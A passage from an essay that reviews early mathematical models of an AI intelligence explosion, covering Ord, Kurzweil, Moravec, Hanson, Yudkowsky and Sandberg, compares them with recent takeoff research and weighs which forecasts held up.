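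Ord restates the boundary in terms of generations of machines, each of which designs the next. Growth is singular if the nth generation is faster than the first by a factor of more than n log n log(log n), and so on with further logarithms. Suppose designing each generation takes the same amount of work. If speed rises as n log n, the total time is infinite, but generations 2 to 1,000,000 together take 3.4 times as long as a single generation at the original speed. If speed rises as n(log n)², all the generations from the second onward, though infinite in number, together take 2.1 times as long. Only the second case is singular, but people living through either would hardly notice the difference.

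Kurzweil preferred growth on the finite side of this boundary. In a 2003 discussion with Moravec, he argued that a network's value to each of its n users grows only with the logarithm of n, so its total value grows as n log n. Metcalfe's law, the usual rule of thumb, gives n², which would lead to a singularity. Kurzweil also rejected the faster equations because he couldn't see how knowledge could become infinite in a finite world, so he was choosing an equation partly by its result, as some growth economists did.

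His earlier derivation had a different weakness. In it, knowledge and technology improved each other, which gave ordinary exponential growth, and he added computing resources that grew exponentially on their own. Sandberg objected that the resources would surely grow faster in a world with more knowledge. With any such feedback, the equations lead to a singularity after all.

Kurzweil thought the double exponential was already visible in long-run data, but such data are easy to read in different ways. Theodore Modis listed turning points in the history of the universe and concluded that complexity was growing along an S-curve and was about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same list and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade.

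### Yudkowsky's case for a sharp takeoff

In 1996, Yudkowsky argued that machines would double their own speed at shrinking intervals. Hanson (1998), a sceptic, wrote in *Singularity* that this was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In the version he quoted, computers would match people in about 2035 at the existing rate of progress.

Yudkowsky developed the argument in a blog debate with Hanson in 2008. He held that past trends are a poor guide because the researchers behind them always had the same kind of brain. If research improves the researcher, each gain affects all later ones. He expected such a process either to stall quickly or to explode, because only a narrow range of returns would produce gradual growth.

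This is the threshold at r = 1, and the point about feedback is sound. But over a limited period, the range of r that gives gradual growth is wider than the threshold suggests. If r is between 0.9 and 1.1, the time each doubling takes differs from the one before by at most about 7%, so after ten doublings the pace has changed by at most about a factor of two. Several recent estimates of r for software are close to this range.

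The two also disagreed about where a takeoff would happen. Yudkowsky thought a small project might suddenly overtake the rest of the world, while Hanson expected many organisations to share the gains. So far AI has required enormous computing power, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, as Hanson would have expected. But Hanson also expected computer simulations of human brains to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, and nobody is close to building one.

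In his 2013 paper, the source of the fizzle and reactor examples, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down how much extra intelligence it expects from reinvesting a given amount, and then say which of these curves are inconsistent with history. He discussed the evolution of the human brain as one source of evidence. This was more a research plan than a result, but Eth and Davidson and others have since done much what he described, using data on software.

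### Which ideas came back

| Idea | Early version | Recent version |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is computing power times efficiency | Moravec, 1999: number of computers times the power of each | Davidson and colleagues, 2026: L = CA |
| Growth can beat every exponential and stay finite | Moravec and Kurzweil, 2003 | Ord, 2026 |
| People always keep some of the work | Hanson, 1998: a fifth of labour's weight | Tadepalli, 2026: the human-only share |
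| The slowest input limits growth | Hanson, 1998: bottlenecks | Jones, 2026: weak links |
| Returns on reinvested intelligence decide the outcome | Yudkowsky, 2013 | Eth and Davidson, 2025 |

These resemblances don't show that the later researchers learned from the earlier ones. Ord calls the work of Solomonoff, Kurzweil and Moravec "little-known", and says he worked out A log A himself before discovering Kurzweil's version. Eth and Davidson's idea of an AI that keeps shortening its own training time leads to the same threshold, but the recent models of machine labour mostly start from Jones's economics.

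The early results were already available. Sandberg's 2010 survey described both Moravec's boundary and Kurzweil's argument, and Sandberg thanks Ord for comments in the acknowledgements. An equation that nobody needed is easy to forget over sixteen years. But the researchers redid much of the work in this case, which is a problem for anyone who defends early models as preparation for later research.

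The models based on economic history had more influence. Coefficient Giving starts from von Foerster's failed forecast and asks what would explain the pattern behind it. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls Hanson's history of growth eras the main attempt its author knows of to explore whether a faster era could follow.

### What failed

Dates predicted by extending a curve did badly. Besides von Foerster's 2026 and Hanson's 2004, Sandberg lists several such dates based on other kinds of data.

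| Data | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Five fundamental shifts in human thought (Hawkins) | Shifts become infinitely frequent | 2053 |
| Economic crises in the West (Nottale and colleagues) | Crises become infinitely frequent | about 2080 |
| Progress in the subfields of physics (LePoire) | Physics starts to slow down | 1925 |

The method lets people choose which events to count, and they remember recent events more easily, so history would seem to be speeding up even if it weren't. Five data points are also far too few to distinguish one accelerating curve from another.

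Broader judgements did better. In his 1993 essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not ended, and many current forecasts fall within it. Hanson noted in 1998 that people who thought hardware was the limiting factor favoured about 2025, when computers as powerful as the brain would become cheap. That estimate also looks reasonable now.

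Hardware was a poorer guide to how self-improvement would work. In Solomonoff's model and Yudkowsky's early argument, AI speeds itself up through faster or cheaper computers. Moravec's list of advances also included better algorithms, but he treated their effect as extra computer speed. The self-improvement loop that AI companies now report runs mainly through software, which people can improve much faster than they can build chip factories. A model driven only by hardware leaves out the fastest part of the loop and gets the generation time wrong.

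Sandberg complained in 2010 of "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur", and thought this might be the hardest problem in the field. The gap has hardly changed. Ord made much the same complaint in 2026 when he remarked that current models describe only a labour explosion.

### How much the record is worth

A list of early ideas that later reappeared is biased, because nobody looks for the ones that didn't. Sandberg's survey gives a fairer sample, since he wrote it before anyone knew which models would matter. It covers 13 theoretical approaches. About half have a clear counterpart in recent work on takeoff, if we count generously and include ordinary S-curves. The rest include a model in which prices swing chaotically and make the future unpredictable, and a model of cities that must innovate at ever shorter intervals to avoid collapse. But the survey leaves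 out any models Sandberg didn't come across or didn't think worth including.

Some matches were also inevitable, because anyone who writes a simple equation for feedback will find a threshold somewhere near proportional returns. That several people found it is evidence that they did the algebra correctly, not that they understood AI. A better test is whether the mechanisms in these models have since appeared in the world. Companies now buy machine researchers, as Solomonoff supposed, and human and machine contributions add together, as in Moravec's equation. But the most important claim, that the feedback loop will keep accelerating, is still unsettled.

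Hanson's case is the most relevant to distant timelines. He put human-level AI at least a century away, yet his 1998 formula for an economy with machine workers has outlasted that forecast and needs only new numbers to be used today. But the record is short. Solomonoff's model is 41 years old and von Foerster's is 66, so none of these models has been tested over centuries. All the AI models also assumed that capable machines were possible, so their record doesn't show how useful such a model would be if they weren't.
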